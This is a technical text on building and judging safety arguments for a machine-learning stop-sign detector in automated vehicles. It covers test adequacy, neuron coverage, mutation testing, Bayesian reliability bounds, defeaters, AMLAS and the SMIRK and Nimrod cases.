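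Accurate labels matter more as the limit on the miss rate gets stricter. Suppose a test route has 3,010 stop signs and the annotators overlook 15 that are partly hidden by branches. If the detector finds the 2,995 labelled signs and misses the other 15, the test report shows no misses, but the true miss rate is 0.5%, five times the limit. A second group of annotators or a survey of the actual signs could reveal the missing labels. Tools can introduce similar errors, and the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in training frameworks and other development tools.

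The table applies the questions to three results from earlier sections. The results and the details of who did the work are invented.

| | Performance test | Fault injection campaign | Error-guessing session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 166 misses among 20,000 signs in four conditions | Alarm for 380 of the 400 weight flips that lost a sign; 40 more flips crashed the program | 31 misses in 60 approaches with fog, low light and a partly hidden sign |
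| Claim | The detector misses at most one sign in 1,000 in use | The range check catches at least 90% of dangerous flips in weights or activations within 100 ms | The detector copes with the three conditions together |
| Bears on the claim? | Yes, because each approach is one trial | Yes for detection; a run on a workstation doesn't test the 100 ms | Yes, as an attempt to refute it |
| Covers the conditions? | Clear days, rain, night and fog, but no snow | Weights only | One level of each condition, in altered photographs |
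| Independent? | A separate team collected the signs | The range check's programmers also wrote the injection program | Outside experts suggested the combination |
| Tools and labels? | One contractor labelled everything, with no second check | The program confirmed every flip | Pasted branches may have unnaturally sharp edges |
| Remaining uncertainty | The weighted upper bound is 0.19% | The share caught is 95%, or 86% if crashes count | The miss rate is between about 38% and 65% for such images |

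The performance test does not adequately support its claim. The estimated miss rate of 0.069% is below the limit, but its upper bound is almost twice the limit. The developer can claim a miss rate below 0.2% if snow is outside the operational design domain, the assumed mix of weather is correct and a second check of the labels finds no serious gaps.

The fault injection campaign is adequate for a narrower claim, that the range check catches at least 90% of the single-bit weight flips that lose a sign without crashing the program. The full claim also needs a campaign on activations, timing tests on the vehicle's chip and evidence that another mechanism handles crashes. Somebody else should also review the injection program, because the people who wrote it also wrote the range check and may have made the same wrong assumption in both.

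The error-guessing session provides enough evidence to justify acting, but not enough to estimate how often the detector fails on real roads. Evidence of danger can reasonably meet a lower standard than evidence of safety, because wrongly dismissing a weakness is usually worse than investigating one that turns out to be harmless. A developer who believes that the pasted branches caused the misses should have to show this with real recordings.

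### Assurance claim points

The answers to these questions belong in the safety argument, but if the developer puts them all in the main line of reasoning, the reader can hardly follow why the vehicle is safe. The developer can avoid this by using assurance claim points, which mark where the argument relies on a separate justification for trusting an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence.

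*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) places six such points in an argument for a trained model and draws them as black squares. The examples in the last column apply these points to the stop-sign detector.

| Point | What the developer must justify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ACP1 | The assumptions about the operating conditions and interfaces are valid | Fog accounts for 1% of stop signs in use |
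| ACP2 | The performance requirements are strict enough for the whole system | Correct detection in 95% of frames is enough for the decision component |
| ACP3 | The training process and choice of model lead to a function that meets its requirements | The network from an autonomous truck is a suitable starting point |
| ACP4 | The training data are sufficient | Photographs from German roads prepare the detector for British ones |
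| ACP5 | The test data are sufficient | The verification set would expose a detector that misses faded signs |
| ACP6 | The results on the test data are sufficient | An average precision of 0.90 implies SR1, SR2 and SR3 |

ACP5 and ACP6 concern test results. For ACP5, Burton and colleagues ask for evidence that the test set can detect faults in the model and that it represents the conditions of use. For ACP6, they ask for a demonstrable correlation between the measured score and the required performance. They also ask for reasons to extend the result to the whole input domain, including causes of failure that nobody has yet identified.

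They tried this on a network that detects pedestrians. They looked for feature maps (groups of activations inside the network) that respond to the lower half of the body, then masked that half in 383 street images. One map was active for 84.6% of pedestrians before masking and 5% after. A test set can include many partly hidden people and still fail to reveal this dependence if, for example, most of them are hidden from the waist up. Part of the drop is expected because the researchers chose maps that respond to the lower body. They also don't report how many masked pedestrians the network missed. The experiment is more useful for finding missing test cases. For the stop-sign detector, engineers could mask each part of the sign in turn and check whether the verification set contains enough signs with that part hidden.

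Annex B, an informative annex of ISO/PAS 8800, includes assurance claim points. The examples in ISO's August 2024 draft support one assumption, one inference and one piece of evidence. The five questions apply mainly to the points for evidence. For assumptions and inferences, the developer needs other support, such as weather records to back up an assumed share of fog or an analysis that links average precision to missed signs.

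### Neuron coverage

A test set is adequate under ACP5 only if it would reveal the faults that matter. Code coverage is almost uninformative for a network, so *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage. This is the share of neurons (the network's basic computing units) whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so the measure at least has room to distinguish between test sets.

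Neuron coverage depends heavily on the chosen threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

They also tested whether higher coverage makes a better test set. They used adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make a network fail, and modified them to activate more neurons. This produced 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images for eight networks. If coverage were a good target, the sets with higher coverage should have exposed more failures.

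| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that made the network fail | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Realism of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread over the network's possible outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

These results are good evidence against generating tests to raise neuron coverage. They are weaker evidence about existing test sets of ordinary photographs, because the researchers measured artificial images and counted only failures caused by attacks. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only a lack of correlation, not that the measure is useless.

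Other studies support this. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared 100 models and found little connection between coverage and robustness. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the earlier successes of coverage-guided tools probably came from their search for adversarial images, regardless of coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study, found that test generation based on gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output, outperformed coverage-driven methods. However, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reaches some positive conclusions about coverage.

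One variant of the measure counts neurons that the tests push beyond the range seen in training. The range check exists to catch such values, so a tester could raise this coverage with damaged frames that the vehicle would reject anyway. The developer can use low coverage as a prompt to look for missing conditions but shouldn't cite high coverage to support a claim in the safety argument.

### Mutation testing

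In mutation testing, engineers plant faults and count how many the test set exposes. In conventional software, they might change "less than" to "less than or equal to" in one line. If all the tests still pass, no test checks that boundary. Fault injection is similar, but it tests a safety mechanism instead of the test set.

*DeepMutation* (2018) applied the idea to neural networks by altering the training data, the training program or the trained network. Before training, *DeepCrime* (2021) inserts faults based on studies of real mistakes, including the taxonomy of deep-learning faults described earlier. Training involves chance, so even two fault-free versions of a network differ slightly. *DeepCrime* therefore trains both the normal and the faulty network several times and counts a fault as exposed only if their results differ by more than chance would explain.

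Suppose healthy versions of the stop-sign detector miss 1.5 of 2,995 test signs on average, and a planted labelling fault doubles this to 3. One training run of each isn't enough to detect the difference reliably. With 20 runs of each, the difference would be much clearer, at about 30 misses against 60, although all the runs share the same test signs. Testing ten planted faults this way would take 220 training runs, including 20 for the healthy network. The amount of training needed limits the method to a short list of faults.

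The undetected faults are the most useful result. If engineers remove every snowy picture from the training data and the test results don't change, the test set may lack snow, or the detector may have learned to handle snow from other pictures. A small set of new photographs of snowy signs would show which explanation is right.

The share of exposed faults is less informative on its own, because it depends on which faults the engineers planted. Almost any test set would expose swapped colour channels, for example. Burton and colleagues list mutation testing among the techniques that could strengthen a combination of evidence. It addresses ACP5 more directly than neuron coverage does, because it measures whether the tests reveal known faults, but it can't show whether they would reveal kinds of fault nobody thought to plant.

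### Failures too rare to test for

Even an excellent test set can't establish a very low failure rate in a reasonable time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) and Butler and Finelli (1993) both set out this limit. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain it with airliners, where a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aircraft of a type. Those aircraft make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes, so the failure rate must be no worse than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

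Suppose a system has run for *n* hours without a failure and the assessor knows nothing else about it. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability of no failure in another *m* hours is

*n* / (*n* + *m*)

When *m* = *n*, this is 50%. Even for that modest confidence, the aircraft's maker would need to test for about 10⁹ hours, or 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies on test, it would still take more than a century.

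The same problem is less extreme for road vehicles. To support a claim of at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles at 95% confidence, a manufacturer needs to drive about 300 million miles without one. A hundred test cars that each drive 100,000 miles a year would take 30 years to cover that distance.

Butler and Finelli also argued that redundancy doesn't remove the difficulty. If the detector and the map cross-check each miss one sign in 1,000, together they would miss one in a million only if their failures are independent. Roadworks could cause both to fail, because a temporary sign is absent from the map and may be dirty or oddly placed. Confirming the one-in-a-million rate by testing the combination directly would take about three million approaches without a miss.

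### Conservative Bayesian inference

Regulators do certify airliners, and the safety record of these aircraft suggests that this is justified. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, this is because assessors already have confidence from the design, reviews and formal verification before the tests begin. Bayesian inference combines such prior confidence with test results, but it normally requires a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements of belief from the assessor, and uses the least favourable distribution that agrees with them.

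Suppose the assessor has a prior confidence θ that the detector's miss rate is at most ε, and wants to know how confident to be that the rate is at most *p* after *n* signs without a miss. In the least favourable case, a good detector has a rate of exactly ε and a bad one has a rate only just above *p*, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible. The confidence is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

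With the limit *p* at 0.1% and ε at a tenth of that, these test sizes give a final confidence of 95%:

| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.01% | Signs needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

Good prior evidence can therefore save thousands of trials, but it has to be separate from the test, such as the record of an earlier detector on similar roads. An assessor who raises θ from 50% to 90% because the developer seems competent cuts the number of trials required by three quarters without learning anything about the detector. A single miss reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the least favourable distribution can place the good detector at a miss rate of exactly zero, which the miss has ruled out. To continue, the assessor must also have stated, before the test, the lowest miss rate they consider plausible.

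The savings matter less when the target is extreme. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, being 90% confident beforehand that the rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ reduces the test from three billion hours to 830 million, which is still impossible. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) cautions that the method doesn't solve every problem of "ultra-high dependability" and that other evidence would have to justify very strong prior beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that naive attempts at conservative assessment can be too optimistic.

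For conventional software, the assessor can hold a stronger kind of belief, that the program contains no critical faults at all. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of 95% confidence in this. After *n* hours without a failure, they conclude, another 10*n* hours without a critical failure are likely. The probabilities below come from applying the worst-case calculation to their example:

| Further operation | No prior information | 95% prior confidence in no critical faults |
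|---|---|---|
| *n*/10 hours | 91% | at least 99.8% |
| *n* hours | 50% | at least 98.7% |
| 10*n* hours | 9% | at least 96.4% |

Most of the confidence comes from the prior, which gives at least a 95% probability of failure-free operation over any length of time before anyone runs a test. The tests mainly improve the prediction for the near future. A gradual release is therefore attractive, because the manufacturer first needs assurance only for a few vehicles over a few months, and their failure-free operation then supports a longer period with more vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* calls this "confidence bootstrapping". Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that, with this approach, 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate for an aircraft.

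The method depends on the fleet's driving hours growing slowly. If a manufacturer tested for 10,000 hours and then 100,000 cars each drove 30 hours in the first month, the fleet would drive 300 times as long as the test, and the guarantee would be barely above the original 95%. The belief in zero faults also suits only some parts of the stop-sign system. It may be reasonable for fifty lines of range-check code, but a neural network almost certainly misses some signs, so its assessor has to use a claim about its failure rate.

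### Scores for confidence in an argument

A safety argument may contain hundreds of claims, and several researchers have proposed calculating an overall confidence score from them. Methods based on Dempster–Shafer theory distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Subjective logic, a related approach, divides an assessor's opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. An assessor can be undecided after five hits and five misses or after no tests at all, but the uncertainty is much greater without tests.

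*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) forms such an opinion for a detector of traffic cones with 2,334 hits and 106 misses. For *r* hits and *s* misses, the three parts are

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

This gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008. The method then adds uncertainty because the quality of the dataset isn't fully known, which is sensible and can easily matter more than the formula. If the detections were as strongly correlated as the stop-sign frames in the earlier example, with a design effect of 67, they would be equivalent to about 36 independent detections, and the uncertainty would rise to about 0.05.

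Combining the scores is harder. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined twelve proposed techniques and found counterexamples to nine. One counterexample applies a Dempster–Shafer method to an argument that engineers have dealt with 21 hazards. With good evidence for every hazard, the top claim scores 0.801. When the score of the evidence for one hazard drops from 0.80 to 0.05, the top claim still scores 0.765, which is high enough for the argument to be accepted. If the analysts then describe 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score falls to 0.079.

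Another technique, which uses a Bayesian network, has a similar weakness. When confidence that the hazard list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. An assessor with almost no confidence that the list was complete could hardly be 86% confident that the system was safe.

Graydon and Holloway object that nobody had shown that typical analysts get trustworthy results with the techniques, though they don't dispute the probability theories. They found two empirical studies. One was an experiment with 31 students, which apparently used the same data to set up a technique and to judge it. The other was a survey that asked 21 safety experts for their opinions about one technique. Graydon and Holloway propose stricter tests: different analysts should get similar scores for the same argument, acceptable arguments for the same system should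 score similarly, and systems with higher scores should later have fewer accidents.

In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby defend careful use of numbers with the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion. Before the invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to a major strategic failure. Their example against numbers is the Challenger disaster. Engineers had serious doubts about seals in low temperatures, but managers relied on quantitative estimates that understated the risk.

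The report withdraws two earlier calculation rules as general recommendations. One multiplied the confidence in the subclaims, and the other added up the doubts. Both give a low result when the evidence for even one subclaim is bad. For example, with 99% confidence for each of 20 hazards and 5% for one more, the product is about 4%. But both also give low results for large arguments in which every subclaim is well supported. With a hundred subclaims at 99% each, the product is 37%, and the sum of doubts reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero.

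In the new method, the assessor first determines why the argument has several subclaims. Suppose a performance test and a code review could each rule out the same fault, and the assessor is 90% confident in each. Multiplying these figures gives 81%, which is lower than the confidence in either check alone, although a second check should not reduce confidence. If the doubts about the two checks are independent, confidence that at least one is right is 99%. If both doubts have the same cause, it is 90%. A method that accounts for these differences is more plausible than one that uses the same formula for all arguments.

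Bloomfield and Rushby report that the counterexamples don't affect their new method. This is progress, but avoiding known counterexamples is a weaker result than passing the tests that Graydon and Holloway proposed. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the calculation only after checking the logic of the argument, and consider it most useful for comparing cost with confidence and finding weak parts of a case. A developer can use scores this way, but shouldn't offer an overall score as the reason to release the vehicle.

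### Looking for reasons an argument may fail

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's wider approach, relies mainly on searching for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt an argument. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, distinguishes reasons why a claim can't be true from reasons why a statement about the evidence could be wrong. A third type is a reason why the evidence, though accurate, doesn't support the claim. For the stop-sign detector, an example of the first type is a recording in which the detector misses a sign in fog. An example of the second is that annotators overlooked hidden signs, and an example of the third is that a haze filter doesn't resemble real fog.

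The developer either refutes a defeater or accepts it as a residual doubt and explains why the remaining risk is tolerable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that until then, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. In the example with 21 hazards, bad evidence for one hazard therefore leaves the whole argument unsupported, and good evidence for the other 20 cannot mask it. The search for defeaters ends when developers and assessors are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. This is a judgement, and people who share an assumption can all overlook the same defeater.

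Some researchers measure progress by counting resolved defeaters, so a score of 12|15 means that the developer has resolved 12 of 15. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that nobody has defined how much each resolved defeater should increase confidence. The remaining three could be trivial or fatal, and a developer can improve the ratio by adding defeaters that are easy to resolve.

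*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes a written record for each one, including the rationale, assumptions and potential impact. The record is particularly important when the developer dismisses a defeater, because reviewers can check the reasoning and reopen the question if an assumption changes. For the objection to the haze filter, the developer might record that the detector missed the same signs in filtered images as in recordings from real fog, that visibility was at least 200 metres in all of them, and that the claim about fog loses its support if the comparison is wrong. A developer who can't make that comparison must justify the remaining risk or exclude fog from the operational design domain.

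## Assembling the safety argument

The developer turns test results into a safety argument by placing each result under the claim it supports and recording what that claim still depends on. For the stop-sign detector, the argument runs from a claim about the vehicle down to individual test records. Results that contradict a claim belong beside it, where the assessor will see them.

### The claims, from the top down

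*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method from the University of York for building such an argument. The method has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a pattern, a reusable piece of argument that the developer completes with the project's claims and evidence.

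The top claim in AMLAS is that, in the defined environment, the component satisfies the safety requirements that the vehicle's engineers allocated to it. The pattern explicitly assumes that those requirements are correct, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to support that assumption.

The BSI use case, which also has Hawkins as first author, builds its argument from five fragments. These correspond to the first five stages of AMLAS and leave out deployment. The use case also excludes hardware and platform faults, for which ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to follow ISO 26262. The five fragments therefore have no place for fault injection, timing tests or closed-loop tests of the map cross-check, so the developer has to add two branches to the argument.

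In the running example, the top claim could be that the AI component and its safety mechanisms let the vehicle pass at most one stop sign in 1,000 without stopping on British roads. The operational design domain has a speed limit of 50 km/h and excludes fog and snow. Unnecessary stops need a second claim with its own limit. Apart from the facts about BSI's data and network, the details in the table are invented.

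| Claim | Evidence | Contrary result or gap | Assumption and its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements: SR1 to SR3 are strict enough for the vehicle | Vehicle safety analysis | Average precision says little about distance along the road, so SR3 lacks support | Braking at 3 m/s² is always available (brake engineers) |
| Data: the images suit British roads | Checks against the data requirements | The images come from German roads and a different camera | The two cameras are comparable (data manager) |
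| Learning: the team chose a suitable model | Development log, internal tests | All candidate models shared one internal test set | A network from a truck is a sound starting point (model developers) |
| Verification: the detector's miss rate is known for each condition | Performance tests, error-guessing tests | 5 misses in 60 approaches with a partly hidden sign in low light | The assumed mix of weather is right (test manager) |
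| Deployment: with its safety mechanisms, the detector meets the top claim | Closed-loop tests, timing tests on the vehicle's chip | The map lacks temporary signs | The map is up to date (map supplier) |
| Hardware and software faults: the vehicle handles them in time | Fault injection, code review | 40 injected faults crashed the program | The memory's error correction works (chip supplier) |

The error-guessing result shows why contrary evidence has to stay in the argument. Excluding fog removes the worst result, 31 misses in 60 approaches, but the same session produced five misses without fog. The developer still has to find out how often a partly hidden sign appears in low light.

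The data branch has a less obvious gap. One of Hawkins's requirements is an equal number of samples of every sign in the British traffic-sign regulations. The regulations define hundreds of signs, but the dataset has 43 classes, and Hawkins merged several wildlife signs into one. Removing German signs from the dataset does not add the missing British ones. A narrower requirement would be enough for a claim about stop signs, but the developer should state that requirement instead of recording the original one as met.

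### Combining the detector and the map cross-check

Suppose a new performance test on British roads, including roadworks, finds that the detector misses 0.3% of stop signs. That is three times the limit in the top claim, so the argument now depends on the map cross-check. AMLAS allows this kind of redundancy, from components without machine learning, to reduce the performance required of the learned component.

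Engineers test the cross-check by deleting the detector's output at randomly chosen signs, and the car still stops in 90% of cases. The developer then calculates

0.3% × 10% = 0.03%

which is well below the limit of 0.1%. However, the second factor should be the share of the detector's real misses that the cross-check fails to catch. When engineers delete the output at the kinds of sign that the detector really misses, the cross-check catches only 60%:

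0.3% × 40% = 0.12%

The difference comes from the temporary signs at roadworks, which often cause both mechanisms to fail together, as described earlier.

| | Signs on the map | Signs missing from the map | All signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs encountered | 150,000 | 10,000 | 160,000 |
| Missed by the detector | 300 (0.2%) | 180 (1.8%) | 480 (0.3%) |
| Of these, caught by the cross-check | 288 (96%) | 0 | 288 (60%) |
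| Signs the vehicle drives past | 12 | 180 | 192 (0.12%) |

Only one sign in 16 is missing from the map, so random deletion seldom tests the signs where the cross-check cannot help. But three in eight of the detector's misses occur at these unmapped signs. Even if the cross-check worked perfectly at mapped signs, 180 misses would remain, a miss rate of 0.11%, which is above the limit. Excluding roadworks and other unmapped signs from the operational design domain would reduce the rate to 0.008%, provided the vehicle can tell when it is approaching one.

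The same mistake can occur within a single detector. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is 80% accurate on each frame, in a system that uses the majority result from several frames. With five independent frames, the majority would be right 94% of the time, but if a parked van hides the pedestrian in all five, taking the majority doesn't help.

Both factors also need confidence bounds, and each 95% bound may be wrong in up to 5% of repetitions. In the worst case, the two bounds are wrong in different repetitions, so at least one is wrong in 10% of them. Two 95% bounds therefore guarantee only 90% confidence in a result that needs both.

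For example, 30 misses in 10,000 signs give an upper bound of 0.41% on the detector's miss rate. If the cross-check fails in 80 of 200 realistic tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 46%. The product is 0.19%, with at least 90% confidence. To guarantee 95% confidence, the developer can calculate each bound at 97.5%, which raises the product to 0.20%.

A simpler method is to run both mechanisms on the same 10,000 approaches and count the signs that the vehicle drives past. Twelve missed signs would give an upper bound of 0.19% at the full 95% confidence. This count also includes the effect of any shared cause that occurs on those roads, even one that nobody anticipated. By either method, the bound is almost twice the limit, so the top claim fails as it stands.

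### A separate branch for faults

The branch for hardware and software faults needs several claims, because each test covers only some of the faults. The earlier injection campaign supports only a claim about how well the range check catches single-bit weight flips. Crashes need a claim about a watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm when the program stops responding. Permanent faults need a claim about the self-test, and faults that corrupt many values at once need their own injection campaign. For software, the back-to-back comparison described earlier would support the claim that the colour channels are in the right order. Until somebody runs these tests, the developer should mark the claims that depend on them as undeveloped.

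The results of this branch are also in different units. Suppose uncaught hardware faults occur at 0.8 FIT, or 0.8 per billion hours. If the vehicle meets six stop signs an hour and drives past 0.12% of them, it drives past about 7.2 million in a billion hours. Further work on the range check would therefore hardly change how many signs the vehicle drives past.

The developer still needs this branch because ISO 26262 suggests a target below 10 FIT at ASIL D for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal, and the functional branch has no evidence about these failures. A low hardware failure rate can't compensate for a detector that misses too many signs, so both branches have to succeed.

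### Reliability claims for learned components

AMLAS sets out which claims the developer should support but leaves the vehicle's engineers to decide the acceptable risk. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) try to link that risk to the model numerically. They identify hazards with HAZOP, the guide-word method described earlier, and build a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that lead to an accident. Analysts can then use the tree to derive a permitted failure rate for each component from a tolerable accident rate.

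For a classifier, that rate is the probability of misclassifying a random input:

λ = ∫ *I*(*x*) Op(*x*) d*x*

Here *I*(*x*) is 1 if the model misclassifies input *x* and 0 otherwise, and Op is the operational profile. To estimate λ, Dong and colleagues measure how often the model gives the right answer for small variations of each sampled image, then combine these results according to the profile. They count only answers that match the true label, because a classifier that answered "dog" to everything would be perfectly robust but wrong on every image that doesn't show a dog.

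This makes a claim such as "0.3% of signs" precise, but it has two weaknesses for the stop-sign detector. First, the definition assumes that successive inputs are independent, which video frames are not. Treating a whole approach as one input avoids this problem, but evidence about variations of single images then no longer applies directly. Second, small variations may leave out the conditions that matter. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a network's tolerance of tiny changes in pixel values is little evidence of how it performs in rain.

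The fault tree can also repeat the mistake with the map. If it contains only "detector misses sign" and "cross-check fails" and treats them as independent, it gives 0.03%. Adding the event "sign missing from the map" gives

(6.25% × 1.8%) + (93.75% × 0.2% × 4%) = 0.12%

The top of the tree needs a justified limit. Dong and colleagues list several principles from existing regulation. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, while British practice requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. They also describe average human performance as a promising reference for many learning systems. To justify a limit of one missed stop sign in 1,000 this way, a developer needs to know how often human drivers miss stop signs on the same roads.

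### SMIRK, a complete published case

Companies seldom publish their safety cases. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) provide what they believe is the first fully open one for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. The team followed AMLAS and produced all 34 documents and other records it requires, even though the operational design domain covers only rural roads in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

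When the radar reports an object that the car would reach in under four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. An input monitor then compresses the relevant part of the image and tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests that the object is unlike those in training, so the system does not brake. The monitor is meant to prevent braking for harmless objects, which in the simulator are cones, cubes and other basic shapes.

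The developers trained the network on three simulated people and tested it internally on two others. An independent team verified it on another three: a woman, a child and a male construction worker. On the 208,884 verification images, the team reported these results:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the input monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
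| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone reported too many false detections, so the safety argument depends on the monitor. But the monitor increased misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Once the monitor rejects an object, the system ignores it for the rest of the approach, so a single wrong rejection can prevent emergency braking for a pedestrian.

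The results by condition cast doubt on Borg and colleagues' conclusion that the component meets all its requirements. Across all distances, the monitor raised the misses from 74 to 87 for the woman and from 4,126 to 4,329 for the child, but from 54 to 2,600 for the construction worker. All the additional misses were within 50 metres. If each person appears in about a third of the images at that range, the system missed the construction worker in roughly 8% of the images showing that person, which is above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues instead single out the child as the most difficult case. The component is also required to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, so the average miss rate of 3.2% isn't enough to support their conclusion.

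The limit in the last row of the table also differs from the written requirement, which allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences. With the monitor, the system has two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, which meets the limit used in the results but not the one in the requirement. This may be an editing mistake, but an assessor should ask which limit the team chose before the test.

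The system tests didn't reveal the problem with the construction worker. The team selected 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of values, such as a distance and a speed, occurred at least once. The construction worker appears in four of them, and the car braked at the first opportunity in all 25. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios, where the pedestrian started only 20 and 15 metres ahead. Both count as passes because the requirement is to brake when a collision is imminent. The tests therefore support the claim that SMIRK brakes promptly, but not that it prevents collisions.

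Borg and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres because it was unreliable there. All the simulated pedestrians had the same radar signature, and the simulator offered few kinds of harmless object. The safety case doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The case is valuable mainly because outsiders can check its claims against the data and find the inconsistencies described above.

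### How arguments go wrong

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

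According to the review, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a way to document this. The developers of the stop-sign system could make a similar mistake with the map cross-check. The first result, 0.03%, is what they hoped for, so nobody asks whether randomly deleted detections resemble real misses. Had it been 0.12%, they would probably have examined the test method at once. They can guard against this by settling the test method before running the test and asking an engineer from outside the team to argue that the vehicle is unsafe.

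Haddon-Cave also found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to the Ministry of Defence when it handed over the work. A safety case for the detector would have the same flaw if it reported the 380 flips that the range check caught but left out the 40 crashes. An assessor can look for such omissions by comparing the number of planned tests with the number of reported results.

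Assumptions are easily lost between organisations. The map supplier may guarantee that the map was correct on delivery, while the vehicle's engineers assume it is correct today, and each can believe the other has dealt with roadworks. Every assumption therefore needs a named owner who has agreed to check it by a stated date. This can be hard to arrange, as Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK's industrial partners were reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

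In a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson concluded more broadly from the Nimrod case that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to notice evidence that it is. She argued that analysts should instead look for ways it could be unsafe. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and having the organisation's own staff write them. Bloomfield and Rushby's search for defeaters also addresses the danger Leveson described, by making the search for objections part of the method.

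Leveson's criticism convincingly describes how people write safety cases, but it is a weaker reason to abandon them. Engineers who are already sure that a system is safe can fill in a compliance checklist just as carelessly. With a written argument, such as the SMIRK safety case, an outsider at least has specific claims to challenge.

### Who judges the argument

The developer writes the argument, but someone else has to decide whether it is good enough. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 requires an assessor who is independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The assessor may work for the same company. An outside assessor isn't necessarily better, since Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved work on the Nimrod without checking it properly. The developer should record what the assessor read, which results they checked and what objections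 they raised.

In many countries, an approval authority also examines the evidence for road vehicles. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems. The manufacturer must explain its safety concept to the authority or a technical service acting for it, which reviews the documents and carries out tests. The regulation helps little with a stop-sign detector, because it was written for motorway-type roads.

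A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. The draft requires a safety case, which would become part of the approval, as well as an audited safety management system, physical tests and reports on the vehicles' performance in use. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A developer should check the final text and the date from which it applies in each country before relying on any clause.

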